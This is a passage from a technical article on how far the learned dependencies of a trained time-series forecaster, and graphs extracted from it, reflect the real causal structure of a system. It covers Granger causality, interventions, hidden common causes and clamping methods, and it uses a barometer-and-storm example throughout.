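# What a trained forecasting model's dependencies reveal about the causal structure of the real system

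## Forecasting models, causal graphs and interventions

A barometer helps people to forecast storms, although it has no effect on them. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and tends to bring a storm some time later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces the example to a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and philosophers have long used it to distinguish prediction from causation. Moving the needle of a dial barometer by hand changes the reading but not the weather. Papineau (1978) observed that the rain would still have come after the pressure drop if the barometer had not moved.

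A model trained to forecast storms from a weather station's logs would benefit from using the barometer readings. Researchers could then apply interpretability methods, which they use to try to work out how a trained model arrives at its outputs, and draw the model's dependencies as a graph with an arrow from barometer to storm. That arrow would describe the model correctly but the atmosphere wrongly, because barometer readings don't cause storms. A model's dependencies can also differ from the real causes in economies, brains and rivers, where nobody knows the correct causal graph in advance.

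### Forecasting from recorded series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times. A multivariate time series consists of several time series recorded side by side, such as hourly pressure, temperature and rainfall. The lag between two values is the number of time steps that separate them.

A forecaster is a model trained to predict the next values of one or more series from their recorded past. Training usually adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its forecasts and the values that followed. *Granger Causality* (Sørensen, 2005), a set of econometrics notes, gives the standard result that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of the next value over all occasions with the same recorded history. So even a perfect forecaster, trained on data from a process that nobody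 disturbed, reproduces the average value that follows each recorded history in that undisturbed process.

The simplest forecaster for several series is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each series as a weighted sum of past values of all of them. With two series and one lag it reads:

X(t) = a·X(t−1) + b·Y(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = c·X(t−1) + d·Y(t−1) + u(t)

The letters a to d are fixed numbers, and e and u are noise that the past does not help predict. If c is zero, the forecast of Y does not depend on X. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function, so no single coefficient shows whether the forecast depends on an input.

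### Causes, effects and the do-operator

Much modern work on causation starts from manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, made this precise for time series by comparing an idle regime, in which the process determines a variable's value, with an intervention regime, in which someone forces the variable to a chosen value at a chosen time. They require the intervention to come from outside the process, leave all earlier and other simultaneous variables unchanged, and affect the future only through the value it changed.

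The usual notation for this is the do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on X = x selects the occasions on which X happened to equal x, while do(X = x) describes a system intervention, in which someone sets X to x in the real process.

A causal graph over time has a node for each variable at each time step and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) calls this the full time graph, and also uses a summary graph with one node per series. In that paper's definition, X has a direct effect on Y if setting X to different values while holding the remaining variables fixed changes the probability distribution of Y. The total effect of X on Y is how Y changes when X is set and the other variables are free to respond.

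Direct and total effects can differ a good deal. Suppose the two VAR equations describe the mechanism itself, with a = 0.5, c = 0.4 and d = 0.3. Raising X by one unit at time t raises Y by 0.4 one step later, and the graph shows this direct effect as an arrow. It has no arrow from X to Y at lag two, yet Y is still 0.32 higher after two steps. Half of the change in X persists for a step and then acts on Y (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20), and part of the first rise in Y carries over (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). Eichler and Didelez give a general recursion that builds the effect at any horizon from the one-step coefficients, provided the recorded series are sufficient to identify it.

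A mediator is a variable on the route from a cause to its effect. For example, falling pressure makes water vapour condense, and the condensation brings rain. Papineau notes that without condensation, the pressure drop would not have brought rain. Whether an arrow counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out condensation, the arrow runs straight from pressure to rain.

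A common cause acts on two variables by separate routes, as pressure acts on the barometer and the storm. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recognised in the 1950s that mediators and common causes can produce the same pattern of conditional independence, which he called screening off. Once the pressure is known, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm. Likewise, once the mediator, condensation, is known, the pressure does not change the probability of rain. Time order does not establish that a predictor is a cause either, since the barometer falls before the storm without causing it.

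Some arithmetic helps here. Measure everything hourly, as deviations from average, and count a fall in pressure as positive. Let the barometer log respond after one hour and the weather after two:

reading(t) = pressure(t−1) + instrument noise

storm(t) = pressure(t−2) + other influences

Give pressure a variance of 1 and each of the other two terms a variance of 0.25, and make all of them normally distributed and independent of each other and from hour to hour. (Real pressure is much smoother than this, but the simplification keeps the sums short.) Over all the hours that follow a reading of 1, the storm variable averages 0.8. It falls short of 1 because part of a typical high reading is noise. If someone sets the reading to 1 by hand, the storm variable averages 0, since the needle acts on nothing. Writing E for the average:

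E[storm(t) | reading(t−1) = 1] = 0.8

E[storm(t) | do(reading(t−1) = 1)] = 0

Training on squared error drives a forecaster towards the 0.8.

### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger wanted a testable definition of causality for economic time series, including pairs that influence each other. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), he credited the idea to a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step. Under his definition, X causes Y if the best forecast of Y from U has a smaller error variance than the best forecast from U without the past of X.

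Nobody has U, and Granger called this part of the definition "completely unreal". In practice, the investigator replaces U with a chosen set of recorded series and, for convenience, considers only linear forecasts. Any causal claim is then relative to that set, and Granger warned that "spurious causality" could arise if the set left out a series that drives two of the others. One example in the 1969 paper has the same structure as the barometer example. An unrecorded series A drives X with a delay, and Y is a noisy measurement of A. The definition makes Y a cause of X within the set {X, Y}. Granger answered that the causal series is A, and that adding it to the set removes the paradox.

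In current usage, X Granger-causes Y when adding X's past to all other recorded history, including Y's own past, improves the best possible forecast of Y. For a correctly specified VAR, this holds exactly when X has a non-zero coefficient at some lag in the equation for Y (Elvira, 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*). In the two-variable system above, that means c ≠ 0.

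Suppose the station logs barometer readings and storms but not the pressure. Without the readings, the best forecast of the next storm value has an error variance of 1.25, which is the variance of the storm series. With the readings, the error variance falls to 0.45, so the readings Granger-cause the storms. The econometrician John Geweke proposed measuring the strength of Granger causality by the logarithm of the ratio of these two variances. The measure is about 1.0 here, and it would be zero if there were no Granger causality.

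Econometricians call Granger causality "predictive causality" because its definition compares two forecast errors and involves no intervention. Sørensen writes that it measures whether one thing happens before another and helps to predict it, "and nothing else". If a war hits a whole economy and two variables respond at different speeds, the quicker one will Granger-cause the slower one. Sørensen also describes a famous 1972 paper in which Christopher Sims found that money Granger-causes output but output does not Granger-cause money. This looked like evidence for the monetarists in their dispute with the Keynesians, but Sims later showed that the conclusion did not hold once the system included interest rates.

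Bodik and Pasche (2024), in *Granger Causality in Extremes*, accept causal language only under causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause of the recorded variables has also been recorded. Otherwise, they recommend the term potential or "prima facie" cause. The philosopher Patrick Suppes used "prima facie cause" in 1970 for an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one. On his account, as summarised in Henschen's *Causality and Probability*, a falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm but not a genuine one.

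A variable can also affect another without Granger-causing it. Buiter's *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* describes economic models in which a government sets a policy instrument by a feedback rule. In those models, the instrument does not Granger-cause its target, yet the government can use it to control the target effectively. In the extreme case where a rule computes the instrument exactly from other recorded series, the instrument's past adds nothing to a forecast that already uses those series, however strongly the instrument affects the target.

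### Four graphs

"The graph" of a forecasting problem can mean any of four different objects. The table shows each one for the station that logs barometer readings and storms but not the pressure.

| Graph | What it is a property of | Meaning of an arrow from X to Y | Arrows in the barometer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System graph | The process that generated the data | X is a direct cause of Y at the stated lag | Pressure → reading (1 hour); pressure → storm (2 hours) |
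| Predictive graph | The probability distribution of the recorded data | X's past improves the best possible forecast of Y beyond all other recorded history | Reading → storm (1 hour) |
| Model graph | One trained forecaster | The forecaster's output for Y depends on its input X | Reading → storm (1 hour), if training found the best forecast |
| Extracted graph | The output of one interpretability method | The method's estimate of an arrow in the model graph | Reading → storm (1 hour), if the method works |

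Three of the four match one another but not the causal structure of the atmosphere. Better forecasting does not help, because the best possible forecast of the next storm value from these logs is 0.8 times the latest reading. A larger network or another century of the same data would only reinforce the misleading arrow.

Recording the pressure does help. A forecast from the pressure log has an error variance of 0.25, and adding the barometer reading leaves it at 0.25. In the predictive graph, arrows from pressure to reading and from pressure to storm replace the arrow from reading to storm, as in the system graph. The weather has not changed; the predictive graph changed because it depends on what the station records. It matches the system graph only under certain conditions, which this simple example meets.

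The model graph can change while the process and the records stay the same. Two people can train forecasters on the same logs and get different functions. For example, if one of them stops training early, that forecaster may still put some weight on the barometer even though the pressure log makes it redundant. The model graph also depends on the training loss. Bodik and Pasche point out that the past of one series can help predict the variance of another without helping predict its mean. Training only on squared error does not reward a forecaster for depending on such a series.

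*Causal-INSIGHT* (Redden, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a method for extracting a "model-implied" graph from a trained forecaster. It does not claim to identify the causal graph of the underlying process without further assumptions. The method uses clamping, which fixes one input at a chosen value, leaves the others unchanged, and records how the forecasts change. The extracted graph is still an estimate of the model's dependencies, and some of its features come from the method. For example, the method keeps at most one arrow between any two series, the one with the larger response. If a forecaster uses X to predict Y and Y to predict X, the extracted graph will therefore omit at least one of those dependencies.

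Clamping is a model intervention because it changes a number fed to the forecaster without changing the real process. Raising the barometer input by one unit raises the best forecaster's storm forecast by 0.8. Moving the barometer's needle by one unit is a system intervention. If the station logs the false reading, the forecast also rises by 0.8, but moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

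## When a predictive dependency is a direct cause

Once the weather station logs the pressure, the best storm forecast no longer depends on the barometer, and the predictive graph matches the system graph. We can show with a short argument that the same match occurs in any system that meets a few premises.

### The argument from prediction to causation

Take one recorded series as the target and call its next value Y. The forecaster's inputs are the values of all the recorded series over the last L time steps, where L is the length of its window. Some of these inputs are direct causes of Y. Write X_S for those and X_Sᶜ for all the others. The process generates Y from its recorded direct causes, from any relevant influences that nobody recorded (U), and from noise (N) that is independent of the recorded past and of U:

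Y = f(X_S, U, N)

This equation assumes that every direct cause acts with a delay of at least one step, since a forecaster has no access to values from the step it is predicting. Hourly records can violate this assumption if an effect takes only a minute. The equation also assumes that the window reaches back far enough to include every true lag.

Now suppose that someone knows all the inputs and wants the probability distribution of Y. The inputs include X_S, and they carry no information about N. A non-cause can therefore matter only through U, in the way that a barometer reading carries information about an unlogged pressure. The next premise closes that route: once the direct causes are known, the other inputs carry no further information about U. It follows that

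p(Y | all inputs) = p(Y | X_S)

and nothing outside X_S can improve the forecast. Every arrow in the predictive graph is then an arrow in the system graph.

The converse, that every direct cause appears in the predictive graph, requires that the inputs can vary separately, with no deterministic ties between them. If Z always equals 2X, for example, a forecaster that computes 0.4·X and another that computes 0.2·Z give identical forecasts on every input the process can produce, so we cannot use data to choose between them.

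The argument so far applies to the best possible forecast. It applies to the model graph only if the trained forecaster has also learned the true conditional distribution of Y.

In the barometer example, the storm's only direct cause is the pressure two hours earlier. If the station logs that pressure, U is empty and the argument holds. If it doesn't, X_S is empty, U is that pressure, and the latest reading provides much information about U.

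In *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, White and Lu (2010) proved that the two kinds of causality are linked in a general class of dynamic systems. If the premise about U holds, which they call conditional exogeneity, then Granger causality holds if and only if a corresponding form of structural causality does.

*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* assumes less than causal sufficiency, which rules out every hidden common cause. It allows hidden variables to drive several candidate causes, and allows the candidates to influence one another in loops, provided that the noise in the target is independent of the past. For example, an unrecorded season could drive both temperature and pressure without distorting the inferred causes of storms, if it affected storms only through those two. But this applies to only one target at a time. If temperature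 becomes the target, pressure carries information about the season, so a false arrow from pressure to temperature can appear. The paper therefore limits its method for recovering the whole graph to systems in which every relevant variable is recorded.

### Theorem 1 of Wang, Wang and Huang

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, turned the argument into a formula that a trained model can approximate. Their Theorem 1 has four named assumptions:

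- A1, conditional exogeneity: "the unobserved process satisfies" U_t ⊥ X_Sᶜ | X_S, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".
- A2, no instantaneous effects: all direct causes act at lags of one step or more.
- A3, lag-window coverage: the window L includes all the direct causes.
- A4, faithfulness: the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies.

Under these assumptions and some regularity conditions, series j at lag ℓ is a direct cause of series i if and only if a quantity called the score gradient energy is greater than zero:

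H = E[(∂ log p(X_i,t | X_<t) / ∂x_j,t−ℓ)²] > 0

Here p(X_i,t | X_<t) is the true probability density of the next value of series i given the recorded past. The derivative measures how fast the logarithm of that density changes with one input. Squaring stops positive and negative changes from cancelling, and E averages over everything the process generates. If H is zero, the distribution of the next value does not depend on that input.

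When the noise is normal with constant variance σ², the formula reduces to H = G/σ², where G is the average squared slope of the best forecast with respect to the input. When the storm forecast includes the recorded pressure, the slope on pressure is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, so H is 4 for the pressure and 0 for the barometer. Without the pressure record, the slope on the barometer reading is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.45, so H is about 1.4 for the barometer. This value is clearly positive even though the barometer is not a cause, because A1 has failed.

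The premise about ties, added in the appendix, requires the inputs to have a density on a rectangle, meaning that each can vary over its range whatever values the others take. This is stricter than the result requires. A day's minimum and maximum temperatures do not fill a rectangle, because the minimum can never exceed the maximum, but each can still vary while the other stays fixed, which is enough for the proof.

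The formula depends on the smoothness conditions more than the argument does. If a floodgate opens when a river passes three metres, the slope of the gate's position with respect to the river level is zero at every level except three metres. An average of squared slopes would therefore miss the river's effect on the gate, but comparing forecasts at two and four metres would detect it.

Transformers, the neural network architecture behind most large language models, appear in the paper's title but not in the theorem. H is a property of the true distribution, and Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits this distribution would work. A low forecast error does not establish how closely a given forecaster fits it. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a perfect forecast changes it by at most 0.01, but adds about 50 to G for that input. Trained networks are usually much smoother than this, but their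 accuracy does not guarantee it.

### How much work faithfulness does

In the textbook violation of faithfulness, X raises Y by 0.4 directly and lowers it by 0.4 through a mediator, so the effects cancel and X and Y look unrelated. Wang and colleagues regard violations as practically non-existent because they require exact coincidences among the parameters, which any small change would destroy. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, by contrast, states that there is "no reason to assume" faithfulness in practice.

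The disagreement matters less for a forecaster with the full recorded past. If the mediator is recorded, the forecaster receives it as an input alongside X. The two routes then no longer cancel, because the forecast can change with X while the mediator stays fixed. The proof of Theorem 1 uses faithfulness only to show that a direct cause has H above zero, and other premises can often show this instead.

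For example, Theorem 4.2 of the double machine learning paper assumes that Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, that no effects run backwards in time, and that nothing affects Y within the same time step. Because the noise is independent of the past, setting the inputs to some values by a system intervention gives Y the same distribution as observing those values. If X's past does not improve the forecast of Y, the observed distribution of Y is the same for any two values of X, given the same remaining history. The distribution under intervention is then also the same, so X is by definition not a direct cause. The proof does not use faithfulness, although in the paper's summary of contributions faithfulness is listed as a requirement among the target and its direct causes. The proof does require both values of X to be possible with the same remaining history, which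 is the premise about ties again.

Faithfulness still does some work in Theorem 1, because A1 allows a hidden variable to be related to the direct causes themselves. Let X and an unrecorded W take fresh values at every step:

X(t) = W(t) + V(t)

Y(t) = X(t−1) − 2·W(t−1) + noise

In this example, W and V are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. But when X is high, W is usually high too, averaging half of X, and the effects of X and W on Y cancel exactly. The best forecast of Y therefore does not depend on X. A1 holds here, and only faithfulness rules the case out. But A1 allows few such cases. If X also depended on its own past, its earlier values would help reveal W, and A1 would fail.

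A variable can also appear in the structural equation for Y without affecting any distribution. Suppose Y is noise multiplied by X, where X is either 1 or −1 and the noise is symmetric around zero. Y then has the same distribution whichever value X takes. Bodik and Pasche point out that Granger causality implies structural causality when the noise is independent of the past, but not the reverse, and that the difference generally matters only for counterfactual statements, which concern what would have happened on one particular occasion. If a direct cause of Y is defined as something whose manipulation changes the distribution of Y, this X is not a direct cause, and the predictive graph correctly omits it.

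*Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2012) drops the faithfulness assumption and allows effects within a time step. Instead, it restricts the functions that can generate the data, for instance to those with additive noise, and requires the noise series to be independent of one another. According to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), the graph is identifiable if the functions are nonlinear with normal additive noise or linear with non-normal additive noise. The alternative is to assume faithfulness after all, and to require that each variable depends on its own past and that the summary graph has no loops.

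### From an arrow to the size of an effect

Even when the predictive graph has the right arrow, the forecaster's slope can differ from the true causal effect. If the coefficient on W in the example above is −1 instead of −2, A1 and faithfulness both hold and the arrow is correct. But the best forecast of Y rises by only 0.5 when X rises by one unit, while the true effect of raising X is still 1. Clamping the forecaster's input to estimate the effect would therefore give half the true value.

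Eichler and Didelez give a condition under which the size of the effect is also right. Given the recorded history, the future of Y must have the same distribution whether X takes a value naturally or someone sets X to that value. The effect can then be calculated from data on the undisturbed process alone, using their version of Pearl's back-door criterion, a rule for deciding when such data suffice. The calculation takes the ordinary forecast given the recorded history, replaces X's natural value with the chosen one, and averages over the rest of the history.

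The worked example is a stationary process with normal distributions. Setting X to x* shifts the average of Y after h steps by x* times the coefficient on the latest value of X in the best h-step forecast. So if the condition holds, a model intervention on a perfect forecaster gives the same result as a system intervention on the process. The condition fails in the example with W because a naturally high X is evidence of a high W, but an X that someone has set is not.

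### A cause that changes only the variance

A harder case for the argument is a cause that changes how widely Y scatters and leaves its average alone. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, built a set of simulations around such causes. A version with a single cause looks like this:

Y(t) = √(1 + X(t−1)²) · η(t)

where η is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If X is 0, Y has a variance of 1 and falls between about −2 and 2 on 95% of occasions. If X is 2, the variance is 5 and the range widens to about ±4.4. Setting X by hand would change the range in the same way, so X is a direct cause. But the average of Y is zero for every value of X, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is therefore always zero. A perfect forecaster of the mean does not depend on X.

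This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem assumes a forecaster that has learned the whole conditional distribution, and this one has learned only the conditional mean. For normal noise whose variance v depends on x, the score gradient energy is the average of ½(v′/v)², where v′ is the slope of v. Here that is the average of 2X²/(1 + X²)², which is positive unless X is always zero. The slope of the mean forecast is zero everywhere, so G is zero too.

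Most forecasters trained on squared error are in this position, including those in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their theorem covers causes that affect only the variance, but their models could not have found such a cause even with unlimited data. The double machine learning paper excludes these causes by assuming that the outcome is a function of its direct causes plus noise with a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a cause that does not change the mean does not change the distribution either.

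Muhammad and colleagues measured how much the training loss affects the graph that a forecaster learns as it trains. They trained one version to minimise squared error. The other version predicted a mean and a variance, and minimised the negative log-likelihood of the observed value under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. They scored each graph by AUROC, the probability that a true arrow ranks above a false one, for which guessing gives 0.5.

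| Simulated system | Squared error | Normal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the arrows affect only the variance | 0.764 | 0.998 |
| Three quarters affect only the variance | 0.633 | 0.997 |
| All affect only the variance | 0.521 | 1.000 |

The squared-error scores are close to the 0.741, 0.630 and 0.500 expected from a method that ranks the mean arrows perfectly and guesses at the others. These simulations use normal noise, which suits the likelihood version exactly. That version still led by 0.110 to 0.322 on another group's benchmark, in which the noise also depends on the past.

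Variance-only effects also occur in real systems. The same paper cites volatility spillovers in finance, where swings in one asset's returns help predict the size of swings in another's, sometimes with no detectable effect on the average return. It also cites work on zebrafish embryos in which changes in a binding protein altered how much retinoic acid levels fluctuated over time, but not their mean.

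A forecaster that predicts a variance as well as a mean can still miss a cause. Muhammad and colleagues show that adding an input lowers the best achievable normal likelihood loss only if the input changes the mean or the variance, so this forecaster would miss a cause that skewed Y's distribution without changing either. The assumption that a forecaster has learned the true conditional distribution is therefore strong, and a good score on an ordinary accuracy measure is weak evidence for it.

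### Which premises data can check

If retraining with a longer window lowers the error on new data, the old window was probably too short. The records can also show whether the other inputs predict one input almost perfectly, in which case the data provide little information about that input's separate effect. An example would be a policy instrument that follows an exact rule based on other recorded series.

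Checks can only partly establish whether the forecaster has learned the true distribution. A better competing model, or forecast errors that still vary with the inputs, would show that it has not, but nobody can run every possible check. Statistical tests also have limits. The double machine learning paper cites a 2020 result by Shah and Peters that no conditional independence test can effectively control its false positive rate in all settings.

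When one series affects another within a single time step, their forecast errors for that step tend to be correlated. Eichler and Didelez note that hidden variables can produce the same correlation, so it is a warning sign but doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't show the direction of an effect. The double machine learning paper constructs two systems with identical data, one in which X acts on Y within the step and one in which Y acts on X.

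Conditional exogeneity is the hardest premise to support with data. Peters and colleagues' method partly checks it by testing whether the residuals, the parts of the data that the fitted model leaves unexplained, are independent. They report that when assumptions such as causal sufficiency fail, the method may give only partial results but mostly avoids wrong answers. The check can fail in the barometer example. But if the pressure did not follow a normal distribution, the error of the best linear storm forecast would depend on the reading even though the two were uncorrelated, and a good enough test would detect that dependence.

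If all the variables are normally distributed, it is impossible to tell from barometer readings and storm records alone whether the barometer causes the storms. In an imaginary atmosphere where it does, with a coefficient of 0.8 and independent noise of variance 0.45, readings and storms would have the same joint distribution as at the real station with no pressure log. Any given forecaster would score the same on both, and every test on the residuals would give the same result. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a barometer works, logging the pressure, or moving the needle and watching the weather.

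## Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause is an unrecorded variable that influences two or more recorded ones. Air pressure is an example when a weather station records barometer readings and storms but not the pressure itself. The station's records would then look the same if barometers caused storms. Hidden common causes are the main reason even a perfect forecaster can depend on inputs that have no effect on its target.

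### Two systems with the same records

In system A, an unrecorded variable Z drives both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + n(t)

These are the barometer station's equations, with Z as the pressure, X as the reading and Y as the storm variable. As before, Z is white noise with variance 1, so its values at different times are unrelated, and the independent noise terms e and n each have variance 0.25.

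X(t−1) and Y(t) both contain Z(t−2), so their covariance is 1. Dividing this by the variance of X, 1.25, gives the slope of 0.8 in the best forecast. The error variance is again 0.45, compared with 1.25 without X. Older values of X and the past of Y contain other values of Z, so they don't improve the forecast.

System B has no hidden variable, and X really does affect Y:

X(t) = white noise with variance 1.25

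Y(t) = 0.8·X(t−1) + m(t)

Here m is independent noise with a variance of 0.45. Suppose that all variables in both systems are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so that their variances and covariances determine their whole distribution. X has a variance of 1.25 in both systems, and so does Y (in system B, 0.8² × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25). The covariance of X(t−1) and Y(t) is 1 in system A and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 in system B. All other covariances are zero in both. The recorded data therefore have the same distribution in both systems, so the best forecaster is also the same.

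| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast of Y(t) | 0.8·X(t−1) | 0.8·X(t−1) |
| Error variance of that forecast | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Change in the forecast when clamping moves X(t−1) from 0 to 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Change in the average of Y(t) when someone sets X(t−1) to 2 instead of 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Error variance of the forecast when someone sets X at random, with variance 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.45 |

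More data or a better extraction method would not separate the two systems. A trained forecaster depends on its training data and on choices unrelated to the system, such as its architecture and random starting weights. The same training procedure is therefore equally likely to produce any given forecaster from system A as from system B. Even a method that recovered the model graph perfectly from the weights would return the same arrow from X to Y for both.

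The forecaster is correct about system A while nobody intervenes, because high values of X do tend to come before high values of Y. But if someone set X at random, the forecaster's error variance would be 2.05, worse than the 1.25 from always forecasting zero.

Systems A and B are two members of a larger family. Keep the equation for X from system A, and let both X and Z act on Y:

Y(t) = b·X(t−1) + (1 − 1.25b)·Z(t−2) + noise

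With a suitable noise variance, every value of b from −0.4 to 2 gives the same records as systems A and B. If b is −0.2, for example, raising X lowers Y, but the forecaster's slope is still 0.8. So the slope does not determine even the sign of the effect. The range of possible values for b widens if Z accounts for more of the variance of X.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, proved a much more general result for variables with finitely many possible values. They studied neural causal models, which use a neural network for each mechanism in a system and can represent any such system exactly, including its response to interventions. But one that reproduces all of a system's observational data can still be wrong about interventions. This is possible for all systems except a set of measure zero, so it would almost certainly be possible for a system picked at random.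 Xia and colleagues conclude that causal inference with these networks needs structural assumptions, such as a known causal graph. Time order is one such assumption, but it does not help with systems A and B, since every cause in both comes before its effect.

Even when no variables are hidden, more passive data may not be enough to predict interventions accurately. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied systems of true-or-false variables in which all the variables are recorded and the noise terms are independent. They proved a lower limit on the worst-case error of any learner that predicts interventions from passive data, and the limit need not shrink to zero as the data grow. The difficulty arises in their systems because some combinations of inputs never occur. In system A, by contrast,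 every value of X occurs, and recording Z would remove the difficulty.

A dependency that stays the same across sites or periods can still be false. In *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Ren (2025) point out that if a hidden variable acts on the recorded ones in the same way everywhere, the false dependency it creates is as stable as a genuine one. For example, a forecaster's reliance on barometers would hold in both Oslo and Lisbon, because barometers work the same way in both cities.

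### Hidden causes that persist

The hidden Z in system A creates a false arrow only because it affects X before it affects Y. If both responded after one step, X(t−1) and Y(t) would depend on unrelated values of Z, and X would not help to forecast Y. But most real hidden causes persist from one step to the next, so they can create a false arrow even when the delays are equal.

Elvira gives a simplified physiological example in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither of those affects the other. If nobody records the breathing, the past of each series contains some information about breathing that helps to forecast the other series. The predictive graph can then have false arrows in both directions between heart rate and blood pressure.

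*Causality Networks* (2014) reports that, in earlier research on physical systems, hidden common causes were more likely to produce arrows in both directions between two variables than a false arrow in only one. Arrows in both directions are therefore some evidence of a hidden common cause, but the evidence is weak because real feedback between the variables also produces them.

False arrows can also be stronger than true ones. Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, worked through a system with two recorded series, X₁ and X₂, and a persistent hidden series Z:

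X₁(t) = 0.9·X₁(t−1) + 0.5·Z(t−1) + noise

X₂(t) = 0.1·X₁(t−1) + 0.1·X₂(t−1) + 0.8·Z(t−1) + noise

Z(t) = 0.9·Z(t−1) + noise

X₂ has no effect on X₁, but a regression of X₁ on the latest recorded values gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.35. The regression for X₂ gives X₁ a coefficient of only 0.08, where the true value is 0.1. Dropping the link with the smaller coefficient would therefore leave only the false one.

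The 0.35 comes from using X₂ to estimate Z. The best linear estimate of Z from the latest values of X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ a weight of about 0.69. Z affects X₁ with a coefficient of 0.5, so X₂ gets a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35. Geiger and colleagues also found conditions under which the recorded series determine the true coefficients, including that the noise is independent and not normally distributed.

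### When clamping reveals a direct cause

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked when the effect of changing a model's input shows that the input is a direct cause of the outcome. They studied prediction from a set of features rather than from time series. To measure the effect of a binary feature, they clamped it to 1 and then to 0, leaving the other features unchanged, and subtracted the second prediction from the first. They then averaged this difference over a dataset.

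Their theorems assume faithfulness and a model that has learned the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. They also require that the outcome not affect any of the features, directly or indirectly. Without this condition, a model could use insurance claims to predict whether a storm had occurred, and it would then depend on an effect of the storm rather than a cause.

A forecaster meets the condition on descendants because its inputs all come from before the moment it forecasts, and Bodik and Pasche quote Granger's axiom that the future cannot influence the past. The inputs include the target's own earlier values, but Y(t−1) is a different node from Y(t) and cannot be its effect. Careless data preparation can still break the condition. For example, a centred moving average includes later measurements in each smoothed value, and the target may have affected those measurements.

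According to Theorem 1, when there are no unrecorded variables and the assumptions above hold, the average effect of clamping an input is non-zero if and only if the input is a direct cause. This is close to the result in the previous section, but effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose that X raises the probability of Y by 0.3 when another cause W is 0, and lowers it by 0.3 when W is 1. If W is 1 half of the time, the average effect is zero although X is a direct cause. This can happen without violating faithfulness if X and W are related. The proof shows only that the prediction depends on X given the other features, which does not guarantee a non-zero average. Wang and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by using squared slopes, which cannot cancel.

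For systems with unrecorded variables, Cheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unrecorded direct cause U of the outcome Y:

- U has an "activator", a recorded variable X that affects it: X → U → Y.
- U has a "proxy", a recorded variable X that it affects: X ← U → Y.
- U is "standalone", with no recorded cause and no recorded effect except Y.

Theorem 2 assumes there are no standalone causes. The average clamping effect is then non-zero for every recorded direct cause, every activator and every proxy.

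In their simulations with hidden variables, Cheng and colleagues count both activators and proxies as correct, and the reported scores are mostly between 84% and 99%. They regard a proxy as a suitable substitute for the hidden cause in explaining a model, which is reasonable for finding out what information the model uses. But predicting the effect of a system intervention requires separating activators from proxies, such as the barometer and X in system A, because Y responds only to changes in the activators.

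Theorem 3 lists three ways an input can have a non-zero clamping effect without being a direct cause, an activator or a proxy. The input may cause a proxy, it may share a hidden cause with a proxy, or there may be an inducing path.

A mercury barometer illustrates the first of these. Its reading depends on the temperature of the room as well as on the pressure. Suppose that the station logs the room temperature and that each degree adds one unit to the next reading. The best storm forecast then subtracts the temperature from the reading before multiplying by 0.8:

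forecast of storm(t) = 0.8·(reading(t−1) − temperature(t−2))

The forecaster depends on the room temperature as strongly as on the barometer, although heating the room affects neither the pressure nor the storms. If the station logged a thermostat setting instead of the temperature, and an unrecorded heater schedule determined both the setting and the temperature, the forecast could depend on the setting in the same way.

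Theorem 4 gives a test for one of these two kinds of false positive. An input that is independent of the outcome when considered alone can be ruled out as a cause. This removes room temperature, which is unrelated to storms on its own and becomes informative only in combination with the barometer reading. The test works only if no other route connects the input to the outcome. In an unheated room, the temperature would vary with the season, and storms might too, so the test would not remove it. Shared seasons and trends are common in time series, which limits the test's usefulness. The test also doesn't remove the barometer, because its readings are related to the storms.

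The test also fails for inducing paths. A collider is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet, as the arrows from pressure and room temperature meet at the barometer reading. On an inducing path between an input and the outcome, every other recorded variable is a collider and also a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. (Cheng and colleagues also describe a relaxed version, in which the variable next to the outcome need not be one of its causes.)

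Suppose that rain in the hills and melting snow both raise a river, and that the river floods a town two valleys away. Meltwater also reaches the town by another stream. The town's forecaster has records of the rain and the river but not of the snowmelt:

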